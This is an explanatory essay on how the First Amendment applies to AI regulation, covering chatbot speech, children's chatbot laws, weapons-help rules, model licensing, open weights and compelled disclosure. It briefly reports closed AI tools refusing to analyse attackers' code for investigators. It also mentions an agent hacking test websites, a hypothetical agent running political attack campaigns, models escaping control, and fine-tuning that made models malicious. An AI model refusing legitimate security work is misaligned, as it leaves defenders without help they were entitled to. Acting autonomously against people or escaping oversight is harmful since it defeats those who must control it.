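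If the user then posts the haiku online, it becomes the user's speech, and the First Amendment protects it as such. Salib's argument covers only the earlier moment, when the model produces the text. He also acknowledges that the user sometimes supplies the content, for example by asking the model to repeat a passage word for word, and suggests that safety laws could exempt these cases.

That leaves a lot of ordinary use, such as correcting an essay or brainstorming a speech. In these cases, Salib treats the model as a tool for speaking. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to regulations of such tools, which include loudspeakers and camping in a park as a protest. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson think AI, like the internet, deserves full protection as a tool.

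Barthold has a good reason to distrust the lower standard. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that large newspapers used, and defended the tax as having nothing to do with what they printed, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983. A state can silence people through their tools, so a court would need to ask why the state is regulating the tool. A limit on loudspeaker noise has a purpose unrelated to the message, but a ban on using word processors to write about immigration is aimed at the message itself.

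Someone who uses a chatbot to translate a pamphlet has a strong claim to free-speech protection, but someone who asks it how to culture a virus has a weak one, because they have contributed only the question.

### The right to hear what nobody has a right to say

The strongest case for protection rests on the listener's rights. Barthold points to *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under federal law, the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court held that the card requirement violated his rights as a reader. Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), which concerned a bookseller convicted over a single obscene book. The Court struck down the law because a seller who is liable for every book on his shelves will stock fewer, leaving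 the public with less to read. A developer who is liable for every sentence a chatbot produces might likewise restrict what it says.

Salib accepts that listeners have rights but thinks they are weak when the speaker has none. His main precedent is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at Stanford, and the government refused him a visa under a law against admitting people who advocated communism. Mandel had no First Amendment rights in Belgium. The academics had a right to hear him, but the Court upheld his exclusion because the government had a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. If a chatbot is likewise a speaker without rights whom Americans would like to hear, a state could restrict its answers fairly easily.

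Sunstein objects that *Kleindienst* is about immigration, where courts defer heavily to the government. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case about a foreigner accused of communist sympathies. Bridges was already living in the United States, so he had speech rights, and the government lost. Salib concludes that the speakers' rights explain the different outcomes. But immigration law has long treated foreigners who live in the country more generously than those asking to come in, and that alone could explain the difference.

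His second example, from outside immigration, is *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. But the Court stressed that prisoners could reach the press in other ways, such as by letter. If a law banned certain answers from every chatbot, readers would have to find the information in another kind of source, which may or may not be easy.

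*Lamont* remains a problem for Salib. He reads it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, which was part of the harm, but the Court also spoke of the reader's own First Amendment rights. Barthold sets *Kleindienst* aside as "a wash" too quickly, since willing listeners lost that case. The precedents don't settle how strong the right to listen is when nobody has a right to speak, so a court could follow *Lamont* to protect a chatbot's political answers or *Kleindienst* to uphold a safety rule.

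### When the output is an act

Much of this argument assumes a person reading a screen, but AI agents also send emails, run programs and spend money. In one early-2024 experiment that Salib cites, an agent built on GPT-4 broke into 11 of 15 test websites without being told which weakness to try. The commands it sent were text, but they had no human audience. A law against such an attack is closer to a law against burglary than to censorship. Daniel Bernstein's encryption code had a better claim to protection because he wanted other programmers to read it.

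Barthold would let states ban discriminatory hiring by AI and regulate a developer's cybersecurity. He worries that officials will relabel speech as "conduct" whenever they dislike it, and in some cases the worry is fair. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who tells an AI agent to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The agent chooses the targets, writes the attacks, tests which ones spread and posts thousands of them. A state responds by banning autonomous electioneering. The man chose hardly any of the words, so his claim to be the speaker is weak, but voters are still reading political messages.

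Barthold concedes that AI agents may one day act with so little human direction that nobody can claim to be their editor. He would still defend the public's right to read what they write, including on Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both sides of this distinction. The free-speech objection to stopping a model from carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control is weak, because those are actions. The case is harder when a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, because it is producing instructions for a human reader.

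### What the courts have said so far

Courts have said very little about whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, and most of it comes from one trial judge in Florida. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on the app Character.AI, including one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app. The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the public has a right to receive information from AI whether or not anybody has a right to supply it.

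In May 2025 Conway refused. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were. She drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had suggested that an algorithm which removes posts supporting a particular position carries out its owner's choice, but had asked whether that is still true when a company lets a language model decide what counts as hateful.

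FIRE filed a brief urging Judge Conway to allow an immediate appeal. She had ruled only that the suit could go ahead, not that a chatbot's words are never speech. The case later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

Meetali Jain, whose organisation brought the suit, told Columbia Journalism Review that words and speech differ and that only speech deserves protection. One proposed test of the difference, which Lawfare attributes to Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, is "speech certainty", under which something counts as speech only if the speaker knows what he is saying when he says it. No developer knows what a chatbot's next sentence will be. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land. He also asks what a judge should do with a newspaper editor who decided to run an article because of a gut feeling or a coin toss.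 Both examples are awkward for any test that measures how much human choice went into a work.

Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, proposes that courts decide case by case, using evidence such as how much of the training data came from humans and how much the prompt shaped the answer. Under that approach, today's chatbots keep their protection because they still have a human link, though they could lose it later. A developer would struggle to know in advance whether its next model's answers would be protected.

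The Minnesota case has so far set little precedent. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which alter a picture of a person to show realistic intimate parts that weren't in the original. Each violation can bring a $500,000 penalty. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban restricts speech based on its content and is too broad. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law.

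On 4 September the court also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case went on. The judge again criticised the delay, found no irreparable harm to xAI and thought the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. The judge did not address whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, so the ruling does not show that AI images are unprotected or that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

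### Chatbots and children

After Setzer's death and others like it, legislators proposed special rules for minors, including California's SB 1119 and the federal GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots that display human-like features. FIRE and Barthold both respond by citing *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court said the state may keep obscene material from children but has no "free-floating power to restrict ideas to which children may be exposed". The Court did not think it mattered that games are interactive or that some are disgusting.

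Barthold argues that a ban on friendly chatbots restricts a kind of conversation because legislators think it is too intimate or persuasive. He expects such a ban to fail strict scrutiny, since teenagers also use these programs for role-play, religious discussion and emotional support. He makes a similar objection to a Michigan bill against chatbots that prioritize validating a minor's beliefs. That objection would apply equally to New York's new limits on sycophantic replies.

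The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, makes the contrary argument in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026). The paper begins with *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), where the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Thayer draws from the decision the broad principle that if a state may restrict something in the physical world, it may use ordinary means, such as age checks, to restrict the digital version. He compares a chatbot to a swimming pool, which the law expects a landowner to fence because children will be drawn to it, and thinks that accounts and age checks could be the fence.

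He advises legislators to avoid rules about content. He thinks a requirement that every chatbot verify its users' ages would be content-neutral, so it would face only intermediate scrutiny and probably survive it. He doubts that anonymity matters much, because a user who talks to a machine doesn't have to fear how neighbours will react.

The pool comparison leaves out a step. Texas could demand proof of age because it already had the power to keep pornography from minors. *Brown* denies states any general power to keep ideas from them, and most of what a chatbot says to a teenager is not pornography. Thayer recognizes this gap and suggests relying on the state's power to protect children from deceptive business practices. That power would justify some rules, such as a ban on false claims of a licence, which Barthold agrees a state could impose. Sewell Setzer's chatbots included some that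 posed as licensed therapists. It would be much harder to use that power to justify checking the identity of everyone who wants help with algebra.

Thayer also says that a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is. The comparison doesn't help his case much, since few people would want the government to check their identity before they wrote in a diary. And his defence of neutral age checks doesn't justify the GUARD Act's ban, which singles out one kind of chatbot for the way it talks.

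The two sides are closer on the worst cases than their rhetoric suggests. Barthold accepts that states can probably stop chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with minors, and he is open to a rule against chatbots persuading a child to commit suicide. A law limited to those subjects would have a fair chance in court, but it would not satisfy the many parents who object to chatbots acting as children's friends at all.

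### Testing a rule against weapons help

A simple safety law might require a frontier model to refuse to give detailed, practical help with making a weapon that could cause mass casualties, and fine the developer if tests show that it doesn't. The table compares this rule with a version that has Salib's buffer zone and with a law that no free country should want. The entries are estimates, since no court has decided a case like this.

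| How a court might see the answer | Test | Weapons rule | With a buffer zone | Rule that models may not criticise the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's or user's own speech | Strict scrutiny | Could survive | Probably fails | Fails |
| A speaker without rights, whom people want to hear | A legitimate and genuine reason, as in *Kleindienst* | Survives | Probably survives | Unclear |
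| A tool for speaking | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably survives | Uncertain | Fails |
| Not speech at all | Rational basis | Survives | Survives | Might survive |

Under strict scrutiny, the state's interest in preventing mass murder is clearly compelling, so the dispute would be over whether the rule is narrowly tailored. Salib thinks a rule confined to the worst outputs, such as instructions for making the nerve agent VX, might pass. Excluding information that is already publicly available, as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does, would help. He could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still let Congress forbid people to give expert advice to designated terrorist groups. However, that law required a known connection with such a group, whereas a chatbot usually answers without information about who is asking.

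A court might instead apply the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets a state punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The weapons rule would fail that test because the developer intends no attack and building a weapon may take months. But *Brandenburg* concerned a speech at a Ku Klux Klan rally, not technical instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to protect a manual for contract killers, although the publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals.

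If the model is a tool, Salib would rely on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). The Court treated a zoning rule for adult cinemas as content-neutral because the city aimed to prevent crime in the neighbourhood, even though officials had to know what a cinema showed to apply the rule. He says a weapons rule similarly aims to prevent deaths, not to suppress ideas. The comparison is imperfect because a weapons recipe does harm through what the reader learns from it, and the Court said two years later, in *Boos v. Barry*, that the effect of speech on its audience is not a side effect of the kind covered by *Renton*. A court could still uphold the rule if it targeted real assistance with especially dangerous substances and not chemistry lessons.

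The last column shows the drawback of the easier tests. The government won *Kleindienst* while enforcing a law aimed at one political doctrine. A precedent that lenient would protect Salib's buffer zone, but it would also help a president who wanted to control what chatbots say about him. Salib would require a genuine reason, and a judge could reject a partisan one as a pretext, but this protects speech less than strict scrutiny does. Barthold's warning about a government that dictates political answers is most persuasive against that kind of control, and less so against the weapons rule, which takes no political side and could survive even under his own view of the First Amendment.

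The tool theory looks like the best compromise for anyone who wants both the safety rule and a firm barrier to political control, but the buffer zone is its main weakness. A legislature could reduce that problem by imposing fines only for answers about the deadly material and treating answers about tear gas or rat poison only as grounds for further testing. The law would then punish much less speech, although a developer facing expensive tests might still train its model to avoid the whole subject.

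## Is it censorship to license AI models or restrict their release?

A government can also act before anyone uses a model, by requiring a licence to release it or by forbidding the developer to publish its weights. No state catastrophic-risk law does either. But SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of dangerous models, and in 2026 the federal government cut off access to two American models and considered restrictions on Chinese ones.

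Critics borrowed their free-speech argument against such measures from the encryption dispute. They argue that if code is speech and model weights are a kind of code, then a licence requirement or a ban on release is a prior restraint.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, now applies the slogan "code is speech" to export controls on language models. It also argues that people need these tools to express themselves, so depriving the public of the best ones threatens their rights. Byrne (2026), a lawyer who represents clients against foreign internet regulators, goes further in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* He regards software development in general as protected expression, unless the developer means to commit a crime or help with one.

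### What the courts decided about software

In 1996 a federal trial judge in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case agreed that source code is speech. In 1999 Bernstein won again when a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the encryption licence was a prior restraint without enough safeguards against abuse. The panel called its holding narrow and said that much software is not expressive at all. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, so Bernstein's victory binds no other court.

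Peter Junger, who taught computer law, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court said that when judges weigh the government's reasons for regulating code, they must consider what the code can do. The export rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing requirement was lawful.

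Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVD films. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that DeCSS was speech but upheld an order forbidding him to post the program or link to it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did when run, rather than the information it conveyed to readers. The precedent is awkward for objectors because Corley lost even though other programmers could read DeCSS and he had posted it with a news story.

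All three courts considered text that people wrote and other people could read, not billions of numbers set by a training run. Appeals court rulings bind only the courts in their own region, and the Supreme Court has never taken up the question.

### Are weights like source code?

Lawfare contributors who analysed SB 1047 in June 2024 disagreed about whether it was good policy but agreed that the free-speech case against it was weak. Their main reason was that nobody writes a model's weights or can read them. Leading experts had needed months of work and a great deal of computing power just to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Under the Supreme Court's test, conduct counts as expression if someone meant to convey a particular message and an audience would probably understand it, and a file of weights meets neither condition.

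Weights might still count as protected speech even though nobody can read them. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital recording of a protest song either, and a state that banned the file would clearly be banning the song. The difference must be that the recording stores something a person composed, while weights store an ability to produce text that nobody has composed yet. So whether weights are protected depends partly on whether a chatbot's answers are, which is still unsettled. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can check her results may also have a better claim than a company that publishes them to win customers, because Bernstein's case was about scientific exchange.

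The paper's second argument is that SB 1047 restricted weights because of what they could do, such as help someone build a biological weapon. The paper predicts that a court would apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*, and uphold the bill. Under that standard, the Supreme Court has accepted much smaller aims than preventing mass death, including preventing petty crime, and it doesn't require the state to choose the rule that restricts speech least.

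On this view, a safety rule could lawfully keep a model off the market altogether. If testers could get a model to design a new bioweapon and the developer had no way to stop it, the developer would have to control who used the model or withhold it until safety research improved. The argument is that such a rule resembles a ban on open fires in a dry year, which also stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison holds only if the rule's purpose is really safety. A town that enforced the fire ban only against protesters would lose in court.

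They concede that the First Amendment gives AI models some protection, because people use them as tools for expression, and that a law against models that criticise the government would be struck down. They also concede that a safety law could fail in court if officials abused it, for example by rejecting every safety certificate unread or deliberately setting a standard no developer can meet. They call these extreme cases. A subtler official could set a standard that is merely very hard to meet, and a judge would find it difficult to tell whether the official was too cautious or hostile to the developer.

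### What a lawful licence would need

Mark and Scher (2025) examine licensing in more detail in *Governing AI R&D*. Both work at organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and favour government approval of frontier models before release, so the legal obstacles they admit deserve attention.

Mark and Scher expect the law to treat training algorithms, model weights and published research differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in ordinary programming languages, discuss them with one another and learn many of them in university courses. Weights are closer to object code, which machines run and people don't normally read. Mark and Scher read *Bernstein* as declining to protect object code, which is weaker than ruling that object code has no protection. Published research has the firmest protection, because courts have long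 defended academic freedom.

A licence to release a model would be what Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint, which works through a permit system rather than a flat ban. The Supreme Court allows some of these. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them, the Court did not outlaw such boards but required safeguards. From this and related cases, Mark and Scher derive four conditions: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a rule that the government must justify any refusal. A permit system that ignores content doesn't need to meet all four. The Court upheld one such system, for large events in Chicago's parks, in 2002.

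It is hard to say whether a safety test ignores content. Testers who want to know if a model can help with a biological attack have to read what it writes, so a court could call the test content-based and apply strict scrutiny. A developer who adjusts a model to pass a weapons test might also change how it talks about elections without meaning to. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and that safety training can worsen some political biases. Mark and Scher think a better understanding of training would reduce this problem. They may be right, but developers don't have that understanding yet.

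They also conclude that no agency could set up such a system on its own authority. Congress would have to pass a law.

### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was close to a licensing requirement, although the United States had no AI licensing law. According to Fortune (2026), it covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone.

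The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the order was most likely an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The department had used such letters fairly often to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and called the weaknesses minor.

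The controls lasted until 30 June. Another Lawfare article describes them as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that they fit the export rules. The department had no ready category for controlling weights because the Trump administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials and Anthropic settled the matter in private, leaving the next company without guidance.

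The order fell well short of Mark and Scher's conditions. Companies had no public standard to meet, and outsiders could not tell what the government thought it had to prove.

President Trump's executive order on AI, also from June, describes federal review of frontier models as voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security notes that he could not have created a licensing requirement without statutory authority, but some analysts think he did so in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, points to the withdrawal of Fable and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which apparently went to only a few American companies at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the review framework voluntary in name only.

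If they are right, defeating a licensing bill doesn't necessarily leave developers freer. A formal system could include published criteria and a right of appeal, while Anthropic had no public criteria to go by in June.

### Forbidding researchers to publish

Mark and Scher see the most serious constitutional problem in a different proposal, classifying some AI research as secret. Its supporters worry that a published training method could help others build dangerous models. Their precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain nuclear research secret from the moment someone produces it.

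A government order against publishing a scientific paper is a classic prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat those words as the test a ban on AI research would have to pass.

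The government won a case of this kind in 1979, when a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. The judge reasoned that free speech is of little use to people killed in a nuclear war. A newspaper then published a letter on the same subject, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

The judge in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. The government would need hard evidence about the research it wanted to suppress. A court might also ask what a ban would achieve if other laboratories were likely to find the same method soon.

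An AI laboratory that chooses to keep a dangerous method secret raises no First Amendment question, because the government has not ordered the secrecy. Scientists have done this before. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard began withholding results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important paper that American scientists held back showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, chose heavy water instead and never had enough of it.

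### Three rules for one dangerous model

Suppose a company trains a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The table compares three rules a legislature might write with such a model in mind. No court has ruled on rules like these, so the last column is an estimate.

| Rule | What it stops | Best free-speech objection | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company must test the model before release | Nothing, apart from the delay | Testers judge what the model writes, and companies may make models blander in order to pass | Good, if the tests are quick and the criteria are public |
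| The company may not publish the weights if the model fails | Copies that anyone can run and alter | Weights are code, and people lose a tool for expression that no company controls | Fair; much better if the law includes the four safeguards |
| Nobody may publish the training method | A paper written by people for other people | It is censorship of science | Poor, without proof of direct and immediate harm |

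The ban on publishing weights is the hardest case to decide. Courts ask whether a content-neutral rule leaves people other ways to communicate, and this one does, because the company could still offer the model through its own website, with filters and monitoring. But the rule would be harder to defend if equally capable weights were already available elsewhere, because it would then restrict one developer without preventing much harm. In 2026 many of the best open-weight models came from developers in China, to whom an American rule would not apply.

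### The 2026 fight over Chinese models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the model's success revived efforts that other officials had blocked the year before. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from dealing with them without a licence. Officials had also discussed a public warning, supply-chain rules, and an executive order requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Just Security lists two more proposals from 2026, to ban Chinese models from government systems and to declare a national emergency in order to restrict commercial dealings.

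The government can generally choose which software its own offices run, but banning Americans from downloading a Chinese model because of its answers about Taiwan would resemble the postal rule in *Lamont*, which burdened Americans who wanted to read foreign propaganda. A ban prompted by hidden security flaws would be easier to defend.

According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition that answered with an open letter on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Meta, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

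The letter's signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers run a model on their own machines without depending on one supplier. They also say that openness makes AI safer, because outside researchers can inspect a model and find its flaws, and because people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that altered copies are hard to trace, but they don't think this justifies a ban. The letter doesn't mention China or free speech.

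Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would mainly protect American AI companies from competition, since terrorists are unlikely to be among those businesses. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China and to act against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

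Amodei didn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test. If the model can't be released, he supports a bar on publishing some weights, even though he rejects a ban on all open-weight models.

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt (2026), accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while asking for measures that would make good ones much harder to build. He argued that safety tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, so a crackdown on distillation hurts cheaper rivals without improving safety. He also warned that mandatory testing could become a box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies can afford.

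Masnick is right about distillation if the danger is a terrorist with a downloaded model. But Amodei was more worried about authoritarian governments using powerful models for war and repression, and a pre-release test does nothing about a model that the Chinese army never releases. Whether testing would shut out small companies depends on which models the law covers. The industry proposals that Amodei praised would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

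The framework the White House settled on in August leaves open models alone. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies submit closed models voluntarily, and that the unpublished text says it does not restrict open models once they are released. Officials had still not restricted Chinese models by 18 November, when Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that they were considering requiring US companies to disclose their use of them. China could also limit the supply. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions.

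### A release nobody can undo

Developers can't take back a model's weights once they have published them. Supporters of open release say this protects liberty. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its users lost the model overnight, but people who had downloaded an open-weight model would still have had their copies. The next day, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and cited the American order as proof that American models were unreliable, according to The Next Web. Weeks later, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Closed American tools refused to analyse the attackers' code, and investigators used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions.

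Open weights also make it harder to control what people can ask a model. DeepSeek's R1, another Chinese model, refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Users of the company's own service could not change this, but anyone running the weights themselves could retrain the model to answer. The same would be true if an American government pressured American companies to suppress a subject. This seems a better civil-liberties argument for open release than the claim that the weights themselves are speech, because it rests on what people can read and say with the model.

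Safety advocates argue that damages paid afterwards, the law's usual remedy for harmful speech, come too late for dangerous model weights. Once a developer releases them, it can't fix the copies or see who is using them. Masnick replies that open-source software has a good record because more people find its flaws and fix them quickly. That works when the people running the software want the fix, but someone using a model to make a weapon doesn't want better safeguards and will keep the old copy.

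The case for withholding a model's weights is stronger when tests show it could help someone make a biological weapon than when it is merely good at hacking. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a released model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, which supports the industry letter's argument. Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He presents this as a question for testing, not an established fact.

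A mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, because the developer can still publish the weights later. But the developer needs a way to show that the delay was a mistake, so the right to a prompt decision and an appeal is very important in a licensing law.

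## Can the state make developers publish safety information?

The main catastrophic-risk laws rely on disclosure. If courts held that a state can't compel companies to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, little of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 would remain. No one could hold a developer to a framework it never had to write, and an auditor in Illinois would have far less to check.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that defends AI transparency laws in court, calls disclosure the lightest form of regulation. But the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak, and courts have spent decades working out how to distinguish required ideological messages, such as the motto on New Hampshire license plates, from required factual disclosures, such as a list of ingredients.

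### Facts, advertising and opinions

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised to women who had used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused injuries. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him, and the Supreme Court upheld the reprimand on this point because an advertiser has very little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services. A rule requiring such information need only be reasonably related to a substantial public interest, as long as it doesn't burden people so heavily that they stop speaking.

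*Central Hudson* (1980) set a stricter test than *Zauderer*. New York had forbidden an electricity company to encourage people to use more power, and the Court struck down the ban. Under the test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, a government that restricts truthful advertising for a lawful product must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The Ninth Circuit applies the same test to required commercial statements that don't qualify for *Zauderer*.

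Both tests apply only to commercial speech. If a court decides that a required statement isn't commercial, it normally applies strict scrutiny and will probably strike down the law. A developer challenging a disclosure rule will therefore argue that the statement isn't commercial or, failing that, that it isn't factual and uncontroversial.

The Supreme Court has usually defined commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction. That definition fits advertisements, but it fits poorly with reports that companies are legally required to write. The Ninth Circuit faced this problem in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), when drug companies challenged an Oregon law that requires them to report pricing information to a state agency. Judge Koh, writing for the court, called tests designed for advertising "inapt" for such reports. The court treated the reports as commercial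 speech and upheld the law.

Whether a statement is uncontroversial depends partly on how settled the facts are. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone shops to give customers a notice about exposure to radio waves. In 2023 it stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because reputable scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI models are, so a law that makes developers warn about those dangers could be blocked for the same reason.

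California lost two more disclosure cases in the Ninth Circuit in 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade group challenged a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to give an opinion about what harms children and then act as censors for the state. Businesses had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, but did not have to publish them. Confidentiality therefore may not save a law that compels opinions.

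The other case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concerned AB 587, which required platforms to report how their terms of service defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The court accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but it objected to making a company explain them in the state's categories, because this would reveal the company's opinions on heated political questions.

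### xAI's lawsuit over training data

AB 2013, California's law on training data, has produced one of the first big tests of whether a state can make AI companies disclose anything, though it isn't a catastrophic-risk law. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics that developers must cover, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also explain how the data serves the system's purpose and whether and why they cleaned it.

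The law requires only a "high-level summary". An illustrator who wants to know whether a developer trained on one of her drawings may learn the name of a dataset, but she won't get a list of works. But the law applies to many developers. It covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

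xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three claims.

xAI's first claim was that the law compels speech. It argued that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems make the law content-based, and that legislators were partly motivated by concern about bias, a politically controversial subject. It also wanted the courts to confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) finds the exemptions argument weak and notes that the statute doesn't require developers to report on bias. He takes the attack on *Zauderer* more seriously because narrowing that precedent would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, along with many financial, environmental and health disclosures unrelated to AI.

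xAI's second argument was that California was taking its trade secrets without paying for them. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company calling AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to Sokhansanj, such a claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy under the law at the time. AB 2013 covers systems released before the legislature passed it, which helps xAI. But the company must also show that the law requires it to reveal an actual trade secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted general summaries without apparent difficulty, and xAI has posted a disclosure naming broad groups of sources, such as public internet data.

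xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague. The Constitution requires laws to be clear enough that people know what they have to do, and AB 2013 doesn't define a "high-level summary". This claim is hard to reconcile with the second, because if xAI doesn't know what the law requires, it can't easily be sure that the law exposes its secrets.

California's defence has a similar weakness. A summary that reveals less protects trade secrets better but is less useful to the public. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) defend the law by pointing out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used training dataset. But the researchers found it by looking inside the dataset. A developer that used the same data might describe it only as "images from the public internet", which would not reveal the abuse material.

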